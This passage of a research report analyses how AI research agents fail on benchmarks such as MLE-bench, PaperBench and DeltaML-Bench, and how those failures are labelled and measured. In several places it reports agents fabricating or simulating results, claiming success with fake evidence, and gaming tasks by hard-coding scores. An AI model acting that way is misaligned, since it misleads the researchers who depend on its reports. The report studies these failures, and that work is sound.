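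Of the two scaffolds, Codex changed direction too rarely and MLEvolve too often. Yan and colleagues counted a pivot whenever an edit changed the main model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation method. People pivoted in 25% of their edits, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. Human scores tended to rise in the three steps after a pivot, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. Since both scaffolds used the same model, the scaffold must have had a large influence on how often the agent pivoted.

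The samples are small, however. The collection has 207 agent trajectories, but 189 of them are branches of 13 MLEvolve searches, and the main comparison uses ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve runs. The 9% for Codex is also fragile, since pooling all its edits gives 2.8%. The rate is below 5% in every long run and around 60% in two runs with only seven and eight edits. The long runs support the claim that Codex pivots less than people do, but they don't establish an exact rate.

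The agents also almost never returned to an approach they had abandoned. Higher-ranked people did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of their returns ended up better than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 chances, and MLEvolve never did in 344. These figures measure the habit that Parikh described on RE-Bench. Codex still recovered from 89% of its drops in score, compared with 79% for the higher-ranked people, and it did so by adjusting its current solution.

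MLEvolve's zero may be partly an artefact, because Yan and colleagues treat each path through its search tree as a separate trajectory. If the search goes back to an old solution and develops it further, it starts a new branch, so the return doesn't appear in either path.

Codex often combined several models into an ensemble, a standard way to win on Kaggle, but 78% of its ensemble edits only changed how much weight each existing model got. When people added or changed a model in an ensemble, their next version was 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve, and when they only changed the weights, it was 5.8 points less likely. Neither kind of edit affected Codex's chance of improving. A labeller who checked only whether the agent had built an ensemble would have missed the problem.

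Human edits are an imperfect baseline for the agents'. People worked over days or weeks, and their public notebooks leave out anything they tried privately. The agents' records include only versions that produced a submission, which leaves out some debugging. Explicit bug fixes appear in 11.1% of human edits and 1.5% of Codex's, but Codex's figure probably understates how much it debugged.

Yan and colleagues then wrote a planning prompt based on what people do and had the scaffold repeat reminders every 30 minutes. Codex's scores improved in five of the seven competitions and stayed within the estimated noise in the other two. Some gains were large. In RANZCR, a chest X-ray competition, the score rose from 0.545, close to guessing, to 0.877.

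To check whether the advice itself had helped, they kept the reminders but removed the planning content. By their own scores, the empty reminders beat the original prompt in three competitions, each time by more than the estimated noise, although the paper reports that the reminders did no better in any competition. In the essay-scoring competition, one of the three, the reminders alone raised the score from 0.771 to 0.796, and the full prompt reached 0.808 and 0.817 in two runs. More than half of that gain may therefore have come from interrupting the agent regularly. Most conditions had only one run, so this could also be luck.

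The prompt cut the share of edits that changed only ensemble weights by about a factor of five. It also included an instruction to keep moving between validation, features, models and ensembles, as people do, but Codex then switched its main type of work less often, in 2.2% of steps, down from 7.1% before. People switched in about 13% to 14% of steps.

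## Experiments that remove the suspected cause

A labeller who marks a failed run as "premature termination" is claiming that the run would have gone better if the agent had kept working. Researchers can test this by preventing agents from stopping and comparing the scores. Several teams have tested such claims, though most changed more than one thing at once.

### Preventing agents from stopping

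PaperBench has the most direct test. Its standard scaffold, BasicAgent, lets the model end a run at any time. Starace and colleagues also built IterativeAgent, which removes that option, so the agent has to use its full 12 hours. IterativeAgent also has different prompts, which encourage the model to work in small steps. They tested it with three of their six models.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change in points |
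|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested | |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested | |

The standard errors are all 0.8 points or less, so luck is an unlikely explanation for any of the three changes.

Claude was the only model that didn't often finish early, so a ban on stopping should have made little difference to it. Its loss of nearly five points probably came from the new prompts, or from having to keep changing work it would otherwise have left alone. Starace and colleagues think the prompts suited OpenAI's reasoning models better. They suspect Claude would beat o1's 24.4% in a version of BasicAgent that removed only the option to stop, but they didn't test one. If new prompts can lower Claude's score by nearly five points, they might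 also account for a good part of o1's eleven-point gain.

Extra hours don't seem to explain much of o1's gain. Tripling IterativeAgent's time limit to 36 hours raised o1's score only from 24.4% to 26.0%, and on the few papers where Starace and colleagues tracked progress, the score mostly levelled off after the first hour. If the ban on stopping helped, it was probably by keeping o1 working through that first hour.

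On MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which doesn't let it stop early, compared with 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with the MLAgentBench agent, which do. But AIDE also differs from the other two in its search method, tools and prompts. Its developers built it for Kaggle competitions, and it searches through a tree of candidate solutions, while the others are general-purpose agents that choose among tools.

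Among valid submissions, AIDE's still won medals more often, at about 16%, compared with 8% for OpenHands and 2% for the MLAgentBench agent. The better submissions could have come from either persistence or a better search. A cleaner test would remove the MLAgentBench agent's "Final Answer" action and change nothing else. Chan and colleagues only reworded the action's description.

### More time and different hardware

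If agents fail because they run out of time, a longer limit should help. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours per competition instead of 24, and its medal rate rose by about a third, from 8.7% to 11.8%. They also raised the maximum number of candidate solutions from 500 to 5,000, which may explain some of the gain. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly after that.

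Starting again helped more than extending a single run. When Chan and colleagues counted a competition as won if any of six separate 24-hour runs earned a medal, GPT-4o's rate was 17.0%. This comparison favours the separate runs, because they total 144 hours and the best of the six is chosen with the grader's help. Even so, a single long run should have come closer if time were the main obstacle. The result is consistent with runs getting stuck on poor approaches, as the RE-Bench agents did.

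Changing the number of GPUs made little difference to how often GPT-4o with AIDE won medals. It won them in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. The two-GPU result is a poor test of whether agents need more computing power, because GPT-4o apparently never used the second GPU. Large neural networks train very slowly without a GPU, so the no-GPU result suggests that GPT-4o was probably winning its medals in competitions where small models are enough, or making little use of the GPU when it had one.

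Neither experiment varied the available memory or disk space, so neither tested the resource failures that Chan and colleagues described, in which agents overloaded the machine's memory or disk.

### Fact checks and memory

The MLAgentBench agent already included a step meant to prevent hallucination, called Fact Check, in which it marks each new statement as confirmed or guessed. Huang and colleagues added this step after preliminary experiments in which the model often claimed improvements from scripts it hadn't run. But 20% of the Claude-1 runs on CIFAR-10 still fell into the hallucination category.

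Huang and colleagues don't report the rate without Fact Check, so the 20% rate with it could be a large improvement or none. That rate still shows that asking a model to check itself isn't enough. The same model writes both the claim and the check, so it could mark a fall in accuracy as a confirmed improvement. A program that compared each claim with the actual output wouldn't have this problem.

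MLAgentBench tested whether agents fail because they forget earlier work. It ran them with and without a Research Log, a file that collects a summary of every step. The scaffold retrieves relevant parts of the log for later prompts. Agents did better without the log on CIFAR-10 and two other well-studied datasets, and on CIFAR-10, Claude-1 without the log could even beat GPT-4 with it. The log seemed to help on harder tasks, but Claude-1 succeeded so rarely on most of them that the evidence is weak.

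Huang and colleagues suggest that a long history distracts the agent on simple tasks. They also noticed that agents with the log tended to attempt bigger changes and then get stuck debugging them. This makes the "debugging" label harder to interpret, because the same model on the same task may get stuck more or less often depending on how the scaffold handles memory. They don't give separate debugging counts for agents with and without the log, so the size of the effect is unknown.

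Newer models can also do worse with extra scaffolding. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested agents that look for findings in large datasets, such as hospital records and company filings. It began with a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, then added a planning step, a memory module or a team of agents. With two Qwen3 models and GPT-5-mini, these additions mostly lowered scores, though planning brought small gains in some settings. The paper suggests, as one possible explanation, that complex scaffolds affect the model's confidence and lead it to end runs too early. If so, "premature termination" would accurately describe such a run, but the cause would be a feature that developers had added to help.

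### Better ideas

If bad plans cause failures, agents should do better when someone gives them good ideas. Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven research competitions, using the MLAgentBench agent with GPT-4o. They ran it alone, with ideas from a second AI agent, and with ideas from people. Neither source of ideas consistently improved the results. In a similar experiment in ResearchGym, the agent got a description of the method that had worked, wrote a correct plan and then failed to implement it.

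Despite these results, the agents' own plans may have been bad. Suppose that half of an agent's plans are sound, that it implements a plan correctly one time in five, and that the two are independent. It then succeeds in 10% of its runs. With perfect plans it would succeed in 20%, and with perfect implementation in 50%. In 40% of runs, both are bad, so correcting only one wouldn't help. A labeller who always blames the earliest mistake would mark half of all runs as "bad plan", although correcting every plan would make only a fifth of those runs succeed.

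### More varied ideas

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, tested a narrower claim about planning, which is that agents fail because their ideas are too similar. The team, mostly at Meta, looked at the first ideas an agent proposes for a task, at most five, and recorded which type of model each would train. They measured diversity with Shannon entropy,

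H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that use model type i. H is 0 if every idea uses the same type, and 3 if the ideas are spread evenly over eight types.

Across 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, agents with more varied ideas won more medals (correlation 0.57). But the data form two clusters, one of stronger language models and one of weaker ones. A stronger model may have more varied ideas and also write better code, in which case the variety might not matter.

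Audran-Reiss and colleagues directly varied how diverse the agents' ideas were. They ran DeepSeek-R1 in two scaffolds on 22 of the easier MLE-bench competitions, ten times each. The normal scaffolds encourage variety by giving the model its earlier ideas, along with instructions to consider different aspects of the solution and to propose a simple idea first, then two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. In the low-diversity version, the researchers dropped both instructions and asked for ideas similar to the earlier ones.

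The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in the other. The share of attempts with a valid submission also fell, from 98% to 92% and 90%. Diversity shouldn't affect whether an agent can produce a valid file, so the researchers read the trajectories to find out why. Most of the missing submissions came from two competitions about converting written text to its spoken form, one in English and one in Russian. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried and failed to use T5, a 2019 language model, until they ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches that worked.

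Those two competitions account for about half of the lost medals. A labeller could reasonably call these failures timeouts, unrecovered bugs or bad plans. Either better coding or a different idea would have prevented them, so the experiment doesn't establish that the cause was planning rather than implementation. Audran-Reiss and colleagues similarly argue that variety helps partly because it raises the chance that an agent will try something it can build.

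Besides reducing variety, the prompt change removed the low-diversity agents' instruction to begin with a simple idea. Simple ideas are more likely to produce a working submission, so losing the instruction could explain some of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that changing the prompt may have had side effects and suggest using separate models for ideas and implementation in future tests.

The researchers conclude that increasing diversity improves performance, but their main experiment only reduced diversity, by asking for similar ideas. That experiment doesn't show that an ordinary agent would benefit from more variety than it already has. They also changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no effect on medals.

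Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, found no link between the variety of solutions an agent tried and its results. They ran six search strategies on 18 research tasks, all with GPT-5.4 and the same code editor and experiment runner. The number of different kinds of solution an agent tried, relative to its number of working attempts, had a correlation of 0.01 with its final improvement. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) had reported a positive link in an earlier version of the benchmark, which had only eight tasks.

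The newer result is weaker evidence against diversity than it looks. It combines runs from all 18 tasks, and the typical improvement ranged from about 0.01 on one task to about 0.9 on another. A ranking of the runs therefore mostly reflects which task each agent worked on, and this could hide a real effect of diversity.

Zou and colleagues also tested more directly whether agents fail by staying with one approach. They modified Autoresearch, a simple agent that makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. The modified version works the same way until progress stalls, then develops several earlier candidates in parallel. This is a good design because the agents differ only after a stall. The modified version's average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.192 for the original. However, results varied a lot between repeated runs, and each average has a standard error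 of roughly 0.01, so the gain could be due to chance.

### A different scaffold for GPT-5

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) reports the largest gain. In each of the benchmark's 48 tasks, the agent receives a research paper, its code and its data, and tries to improve on the published result. The paper compares Modular, a scaffold adapted from METR's work on RE-Bench, with the authors' own scaffold, ARG. ARG explores a tree of solutions, goes back to earlier ones, analyses failures to guide debugging, and selects which parts of the history the model sees.

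Each agent had four runs of up to six hours per task, and then two runs of up to 12 hours. The table shows the share of runs that beat the published result.

| Model | Modular, 6 hours | ARG, 6 hours | Modular, 12 hours | ARG, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.4% | 33.9% | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5% | 30.2% | 22.9% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's success rate more than tripled, from 18 of 192 runs to 65. Claude's results were mixed. With the 12-hour limit, it did slightly worse in ARG, but by only three runs out of 96. GPT-5 was well behind Claude in Modular and ahead of it in ARG, just as o1 overtook Claude when Starace and colleagues changed PaperBench's scaffold. Anyone who compared the two models in a single scaffold could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was better at research.

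GPT-5 didn't improve by working longer. With the six-hour limit, its runs averaged 4.2 hours in Modular and 2.4 hours in ARG, where it also used slightly fewer tokens. Premature termination is therefore unlikely to explain its poor results in Modular.

Cheating doesn't explain the gap either. Moukpe and colleagues used programs and language models to check whether agents gamed the task, for example by writing a fixed score into the code. They flagged 10.9% of GPT-5's six-hour runs in Modular and none in ARG. The scoring rules suggest that flagged runs count as failures. Even if all of them would otherwise have succeeded, GPT-5's success rate in Modular would have been only about 20%. For Claude, they flagged 33.3% of the six-hour Modular runs and 47.9% of the 12-hour ones, so cheating could account for much more of its apparent failure. They didn't measure how often these checks were wrong.

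It's still unclear which part of ARG helped GPT-5, because Moukpe and colleagues changed the search, failure analysis, memory and debugging limits together and didn't remove them one at a time. They also compared their own scaffold with one they had adapted, and may have put more effort into making ARG work well. These problems don't mean the gain isn't real, but the gain can't confirm a label such as "poor backtracking" or "lost context".

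### Which explanations survive

Premature termination has the best experimental support as a cause of failure, at least for o1 and o3-mini on PaperBench, although the new prompts may explain part of the improvement. A lack of varied ideas also has some support, but mainly for agents that also struggle to implement their ideas. There is little evidence that the MLE-bench agents failed for lack of time or GPUs. Nobody has properly tested the hallucination label, because Huang and colleagues don't compare runs with and without Fact Check.

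In TraceML, Yan and colleagues ran a control that kept the regular reminders but removed the advice. The PaperBench, MLE-bench and DeltaML-Bench comparisons had no such control. For one, PaperBench would have needed two more versions of its agent, one with only the ban on stopping and one with only the new prompts.

GPT-5's results suggest that the scaffold was partly at fault, though not that it was the only problem. On the seven tasks about graphs and molecules, GPT-5 failed in all 28 of its six-hour Modular runs, and a labeller might have attributed this to a lack of subject knowledge. In ARG it succeeded in five of 28 runs, so it had enough knowledge to improve on at least some of the published results.

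But a scaffold can raise the score by doing something the model does badly, without making the model any better at it. If GPT-5 is poor at deciding when to abandon an approach, ARG can make that decision for it. If o1 is poor at judging whether it has finished, IterativeAgent can keep it working. Both abilities still matter when a scaffold can't take over. ARG can return to an earlier solution because each one has a score, but an agent with an open research question often has no score and has to work out for itself that an idea has failed.

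## Which stages are blamed most

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that agents running on Claude-1 most often failed because they got stuck on their own bugs. In 2026, researchers more often blame poor judgement, missing checks and misleading reports. Better models probably explain part of this change, but researchers have also moved to different tasks and look for different problems. Even within a single study, the stage blamed most depends on how the researchers count failures.

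### Six categories on four benchmarks

The table shows how the main accounts of each benchmark treat the six common categories. "Counted" means researchers assigned the category to individual runs, and "described" means they reported the failure without a rate. The MLAgentBench column covers only the CIFAR-10 runs from the 2023 preprint, and the RE-Bench column covers only what Parikh described in his interview.

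| Category | MLAgentBench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated result | Counted | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Bad plan | Counted | Not reported | Not reported | Described |
| Unrecovered bug | Counted | Described | Described | Not reported |
| Timeout | Not reported | Described, as poor planning for time | Described, as poor planning for time | Not reported |
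| Resource exhaustion | Counted, for context length only | Described | Not reported | Not reported |
| Premature termination | Not reported | Described | Described | Not reported |

All four counts come from Huang and colleagues, who labelled runs on one task. No category has a count on two benchmarks, so it's impossible to compare, for example, how often agents stop early on MLE-bench and PaperBench.

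Some failures are missing because the set-up ruled them out. On MLE-bench, only GPT-4o ran in scaffolds that let it stop early. On PaperBench, the agent has little chance to choose a bad research approach, because the paper it must replicate supplies the method.

Other failures are missing because nobody had much reason to look for them. A made-up result can't raise an agent's score on MLE-bench, where the grader reads only a file of predictions, or on PaperBench, where the evaluators rerun the code. RE-Bench is similar, since METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* lists a scoring function for its environments. The agents may still have made up results in their notes and summaries.

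Huang and colleagues had no category for running out of time or actions, so an agent that used its last action in the middle of a repair would presumably have counted as stuck in debugging.

Studies also define premature termination differently. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, it means that the agent finishes its scripts or experiment plan but stops without running the experiment. Fei and colleagues use the term for an agent that gives up as soon as it meets a problem. On PaperBench, many of the early stops came from agents that claimed to have finished. An agent that runs one small experiment, announces success and quits with ten hours left has stopped early by PaperBench's standard but fits neither of the other definitions. *FIRE-Bench* might classify this as "laziness", its category for experiments run on very few samples.

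"Impatience" has two nearly opposite meanings. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks on language models, uses it for an agent that gave up on its approach too soon, killing a ten-hour training run although it knew it had about 21 hours left. In ResearchGym, it mainly means that an agent sticks too long with the first approach that runs and keeps patching it.

### From debugging to reporting

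The next table sorts each study's main failures into the five stages. It includes *Agent Laboratory* (2025), a system that reviews literature, runs experiments and writes a report.

| Study | Main failures | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | Bugs never repaired (Claude-1); bad plans (GPT-4) | Coding and debugging; planning |
| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Stopping early; unchecked files; overloaded machines | Checking and stopping; running experiments |
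| Parikh on RE-Bench, 2024 | Retrying the first approach; idle GPUs | Planning; running experiments |
| *Agent Laboratory*, January 2025 | Token and step limits; 0% accuracy left uncorrected | Running experiments; checking and stopping |
| Starace and colleagues, April 2025 | Stopping early; code that hardly ran | Checking and stopping; coding and debugging |
| Chen and colleagues, May 2025 | Faked results; methods never implemented | Interpreting and reporting |
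| *InnovatorBench*, October 2025 | Killing a training run too soon; faulty scripts | Running experiments; coding and debugging |
| Trehan and Chopra, 2026 | Replacing the planned method; announcing success after failure | Coding and debugging; interpreting and reporting |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues, 2026 | Overconfidence in weak hypotheses; poor use of time | Planning; running experiments |
| Kirgis and colleagues, 2026 | Misjudging the evidence; not returning to exploration | Interpreting and reporting; planning |
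| Fei and colleagues, 2026 | Unsupported claims; known flaws left in place | Interpreting and reporting; checking and stopping |

The prominent failures shifted roughly from debugging and context limits in 2023 to early stopping and poor use of time in 2024 and 2025, then to judgement and reporting in 2026. But the periods overlap a lot. Huang and colleagues already classified a fifth of the Claude-1 runs as hallucination, and Chen and colleagues found widespread fabrication only a month after the PaperBench study appeared.

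The older failures also persisted. In January 2025, *Agent Laboratory* still ran into token limits when it retrieved papers or printed long outputs. Its agents also often wrote Python's exit command into their code, which shut down the system, so the developers had to detect and remove the command. *InnovatorBench* found that an agent with access to a correct solution could do worse than one that had to find its own, because small errors in its training and inference scripts ruined the result. *FIRE-Bench*, from February 2026, has categories for premature termination and endless loops. In August 2026, Fei and colleagues recorded premature termination in 16% of their runs.

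This trend is a change in which failures researchers emphasize. The studies don't provide comparable rates from each year, so it is unclear whether agents' behaviour changed as much.

### Why the emphasis may have moved

Better models could have shifted blame away from engineering by making fewer coding errors. AutoResearchEval allows a partial test of this, because six of its models worked on the same tasks in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 received 65 engineering labels over its 100 runs, the fewest of any agent, and Qwen3.7-Max received 210, the most. Opus received 1,331 labels for all other kinds of failure, and Qwen received 1,608. Opus thus had less than a third as many engineering labels as Qwen, but only 17% fewer of the rest. If models in general improve in this way, judgement and reporting will make up a growing share of failures even as agents get better at both.

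However, the judge's quotas exaggerate the pattern, because when an agent made few coding errors, the judge had to fill its list with other problems. Better evidence comes from *ML-AutoResearch*, which found that frontier models avoided the editing loops that weaker ones got stuck in.

The tasks have also changed. An agent in a Kaggle competition submits predictions, so the grader has no report to check for exaggerated claims. AutoResearchEval's agents had to write a paper and then review it. Their most common failure was finding a serious flaw during self-review and not fixing it, which couldn't have appeared on a benchmark that doesn't require a review.

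Tasks can hide coding failures too. Fei and colleagues point out that execution looks like a solved problem when a benchmark supplies a working environment and a known starting point, where many engineering failures occur. In AutoResearchEval, agents had no internet access on the 30 scored tasks, so the count of poor literature searches mostly reflects the other 70.

Finally, researchers may find more of the failures they look for. The 2023 preprint suggests checking trajectories against a set of questions, and its only example is whether the agent was stuck on debugging. Wu and colleagues, who later read traces of the same agent, had no category for debugging. For part of their study, Chen and colleagues gave annotators a list of hallucination types to confirm or reject, so that part could not have identified debugging as the main problem.

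Two runs from AutoResearchEval show how much a failure's label can depend on what the labeller is interested in. In one, Qwen3.7-Max was measuring the error of a weather forecast. After its code crashed, the agent fixed half of the formula but still divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of longitudes (240). This inflated the error by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41, so the agent reported 37.9 metres instead of 26.9. Fei and colleagues use the run as an example of an engineering failure.

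In the other run, MiniMax-M3 modelled how batteries age and concluded that one kind of damage was practically undetectable from voltage measurements. It presented this as a critical finding that contradicted a published paper, but the result came from a tenfold unit error. Fei and colleagues use this run as an example of too little scepticism, which they class as a lack of cognitive depth. In both runs, the agent reported a wrong number because of a bug that didn't cause a crash. Each label is reasonable, but a team more interested in code might have put both runs under debugging.

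Researchers could separate these explanations by labelling the 2023 trajectories with a 2026 taxonomy, or by giving Claude-1 and a current model the same open-ended tasks. None of these studies did either, so it's unclear how much of the trend comes from better models.

### Three ways to count the same labels

Fei and colleagues publish a count for each of their 45 patterns, and adding these up gives a total for each stage.

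| Stage | Patterns | Labels | Share of all labels | Labels per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 6 | 1,600 | 12.6% | 267 |
| Retrieval | 6 | 1,261 | 9.9% | 210 |
| Execution | 8 | 1,788 | 14.1% | 224 |
| Analysis | 7 | 2,697 | 21.2% | 385 |
| Writing | 4 | 1,919 | 15.1% | 480 |
| Self-review | 6 | 1,791 | 14.1% | 299 |
| Across stages | 8 | 1,656 | 13.0% | 207 |

Which stage is worst depends on which of three reasonable measures is used. Analysis has the most labels, writing has the most labels per pattern, and self-review has the most common single pattern.

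Fei and colleagues write that failures concentrate heavily in self-review, but self-review has only three more labels than execution. Its average per pattern is low partly because two of its six patterns have only four labels between them. Without those two, the average rises from 299 to 447, the second highest. In this report's five stages, analysis and writing both fall under interpreting and reporting, which then has 4,616 labels, or 36% of the total.

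The number of patterns matters even more for the claim that engineering failures are rare. Seven of the 45 patterns count as engineering, and they account for 1,002 labels, compared with 11,710 for the other 38. That is a ratio of almost 12 to one. But a taxonomy with more patterns for judgement than for engineering gives a judge more ways to record bad judgement. Per pattern, the averages are

1,002 / 7 ≈ 143 for engineering and 11,710 / 38 ≈ 308 for the rest,

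which is a ratio of only about two to one. A pattern counts at most once per run, so the average engineering pattern appears in 18% of the 800 runs and the average pattern of any other kind in 39%. Engineering failures are still the less common kind, but the gap is much smaller than the totals suggest.

The average per pattern also depends on how the researchers divide failures into patterns. If Fei and colleagues had split "faulty or unstable code" into crashes and numerical errors, engineering's total would probably have gone up and its average down for the same agent behavior.

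Counting each pattern once per run also hides repeated errors. An agent that makes five coding mistakes in a run gets only one label for faulty code. This probably helps explain why execution received only 14% of the labels, even though its quota was normally ten of the 28 problems the judge had to find in each run, and no other stage had a quota above four.

The totals also leave out 4,512 partial labels, which mark failures that the judge raised but qualified. Engineering accounts for 19% of these, and including them would raise engineering's share of all labels from 7.9% to 10.8%. Analysis would stay first, but execution would move from fourth to second and writing would fall from second to fifth.

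### Where the trouble starts

None of these totals separates an early mistake from its consequences. Two studies from 2026 try to, but both cover mostly software and terminal tasks, so their percentages may not apply to machine-learning research agents.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,967 mistakes from agents that were fixing software or working in a terminal. An LLM judge sorted the mistakes into ten families and labelled each mistake as either a root fault, meaning a new error, or a consequence of an earlier mistake. The last column of the table is an estimate of the number of root faults, calculated by multiplying the paper's figures.

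| Family | Mistakes | Share that are root faults | Estimated root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action (such as invalid commands and incomplete edits) | 3,144 | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | 1,674 | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | 749 | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment | 479 | 75% | 360 |
| Six smaller families | 921 | 45% | 410 |

Action accounts for 45.1% of all mistakes and planning for 24.0%, a ratio of about 1.9 to 1. Among root faults, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1. Planning and reasoning together account for fewer mistakes than action (2,423 against 3,144) but more root faults (about 1,290 against 1,100).

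Mistakes in carrying out a plan pile up because one error makes the next much more likely. On the software tasks, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the step before was correct, compared with 40.4% when it was wrong. One false belief about which library version is installed can cause a long series of failed commands, and each one adds to the action total. The share of mistakes that are root faults falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, so a labeller who concentrates on the end of the log will mostly see the consequences of earlier mistakes.

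Rahman and colleagues also looked at the first mistake in each of 1,122 runs and found that 46% were in planning and reasoning and 24% in action. They conclude that reasoning and planning start failures, while faulty actions are mostly symptoms. Most faulty actions are symptoms, but the 35% that are root faults still outnumber the root faults in any other family. The first-mistake figures also leave out many failures, because about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake and went wrong gradually.

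The judge never used its category for overconfidence, defined as unwarranted certainty, whereas Garikaparthi and colleagues put overconfidence first in their list for ResearchGym. Perhaps agents are less overconfident when tests can prove them wrong, but the judge could also have put the same behaviour in similar categories, such as "misjudged progress" and "no verification".

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked at when runs go wrong. They dated three moments in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks:

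- **The decisive error**, which determines the eventual failure, came at a median of step 7.
- **The point of no return**, after which the agent never recovered, came at about step 12.
- **The first visible sign** of the failure came at about step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Agents usually had little time to recover: the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return within a run was one step, and in 39% of runs the decisive error was itself the point of no return. The median step for the point of no return is five steps later than the median for the decisive error because some runs stayed recoverable for a long time, including 239 for more than ten steps.

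In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to move into the project's folder failed without an error message. The agent carried on as if it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when Git, which tracks changes to code, returned an error because the folder wasn't a repository. Someone who started from that error would probably blame a coding or set-up problem, 21 steps after the decisive error.

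Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to agents misusing information they already had or could have checked. The most common type, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. Lack of knowledge or skill accounts for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for 9.4%. The 9.4% is probably too low, because they excluded 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs, which crashed or never finished, mostly due to infrastructure problems.

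In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem after the point of no return. These runs account for 39% of all steps that agents wasted after that point. A labeller who goes by how an agent spent its time would call many of these runs debugging failures, although an earlier wrong belief had made the debugging hopeless. Some of the Claude-1 runs that Huang and colleagues labelled as stuck in debugging may have failed this way.

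In the study by Zhao and colleagues, visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This seems to strongly support blaming a lack of checking, but agents in successful runs had more time to respond. The study counted only responses before the point of no return. Successful runs have no such point, so their agents had the whole run to respond, while agents in failed runs often had a step or two after the decisive error.

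Their results on fabrication matter most for the apparent shift towards failures at the reporting stage. In 26% of failed runs, agents claimed success with fake evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return. The agent usually made up a result because the task had already gone wrong, so a count of root causes would leave out most of the fabrications that a count of every failure would include.

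Chen and colleagues saw a similar sequence in research agents, which often simulated results after failing to fix an error. Some of the reporting failures that researchers emphasize in 2026 may therefore have begun as planning or coding failures. This can't explain all of them, because in the overclaiming that Fei and colleagues found, the experiment had often run, but the agent concluded more than its results supported.

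## How reliable the labels are

If two people label the same runs separately and mostly agree, the categories are at least clear enough to use. The main papers on MLAgentBench, MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench don't report such a comparison for failure categories. Starace and colleagues compared PaperBench's LLM judge with human graders, but only on scores. A judge can correctly mark a script as failing to reproduce a result without identifying the cause, such as the agent running out of time or misreading the paper.

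Nobody knows how many of the MLAgentBench labels a second reader would have changed. In a sample of perhaps 25 runs, moving three into or out of a category changes its share by 12 percentage points.

### Cohen's kappa

The share of runs on which two people agree is a poor measure when a category is rare, because they agree on nearly every run just by not marking it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

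κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person had given out the same number of labels at random.

Suppose two people label 100 runs, each marks five as hallucinated, and three of the marked runs are the same. They agree on those three and on the 93 that neither marked, which is 96% of the runs. By chance, both would mark 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of runs and both would leave 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% unmarked, so pₑ is 0.905 and

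κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58.

If two people each marked 5 of 100 runs as showing a rare failure, with no marked run in common, they would still agree on 90% of runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be slightly below zero. Agreement of 96% is much stronger evidence that the labels are reliable when the category is common. If each person marked 50 of the 100 runs and 48 of those were the same, kappa would be 0.92.

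### What later studies measured

Several later studies do report kappa. MAST is a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in groups of cooperating agents. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents ask for help when a task leaves out something they need. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studied agents that solve puzzles together.

| Study | Who is compared | What they labelled | Kappa |
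|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Three experts, in their fifth round | 45 patterns in 50 runs | 0.85 |
| Fei and colleagues | LLM judge and experts | The same 50 runs | 0.75 by pattern, 0.83 by root cause |
| Barke and colleagues | Three annotators | Nine categories in 30 runs | 0.89 |
| MAST | Expert annotators | 14 failure modes | 0.88 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two annotators per run | Root causes in 1,184 failed runs | 0.83 |
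| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four experts | Grounding (roughly, whether agents confirmed facts before relying on them) | 0.398 |
| Trinh and colleagues | An LLM judge and itself | Failure modes | 0.928 |

Ranking the studies by these numbers would be a mistake, because kappa depends on how many categories there are and how common each one is.

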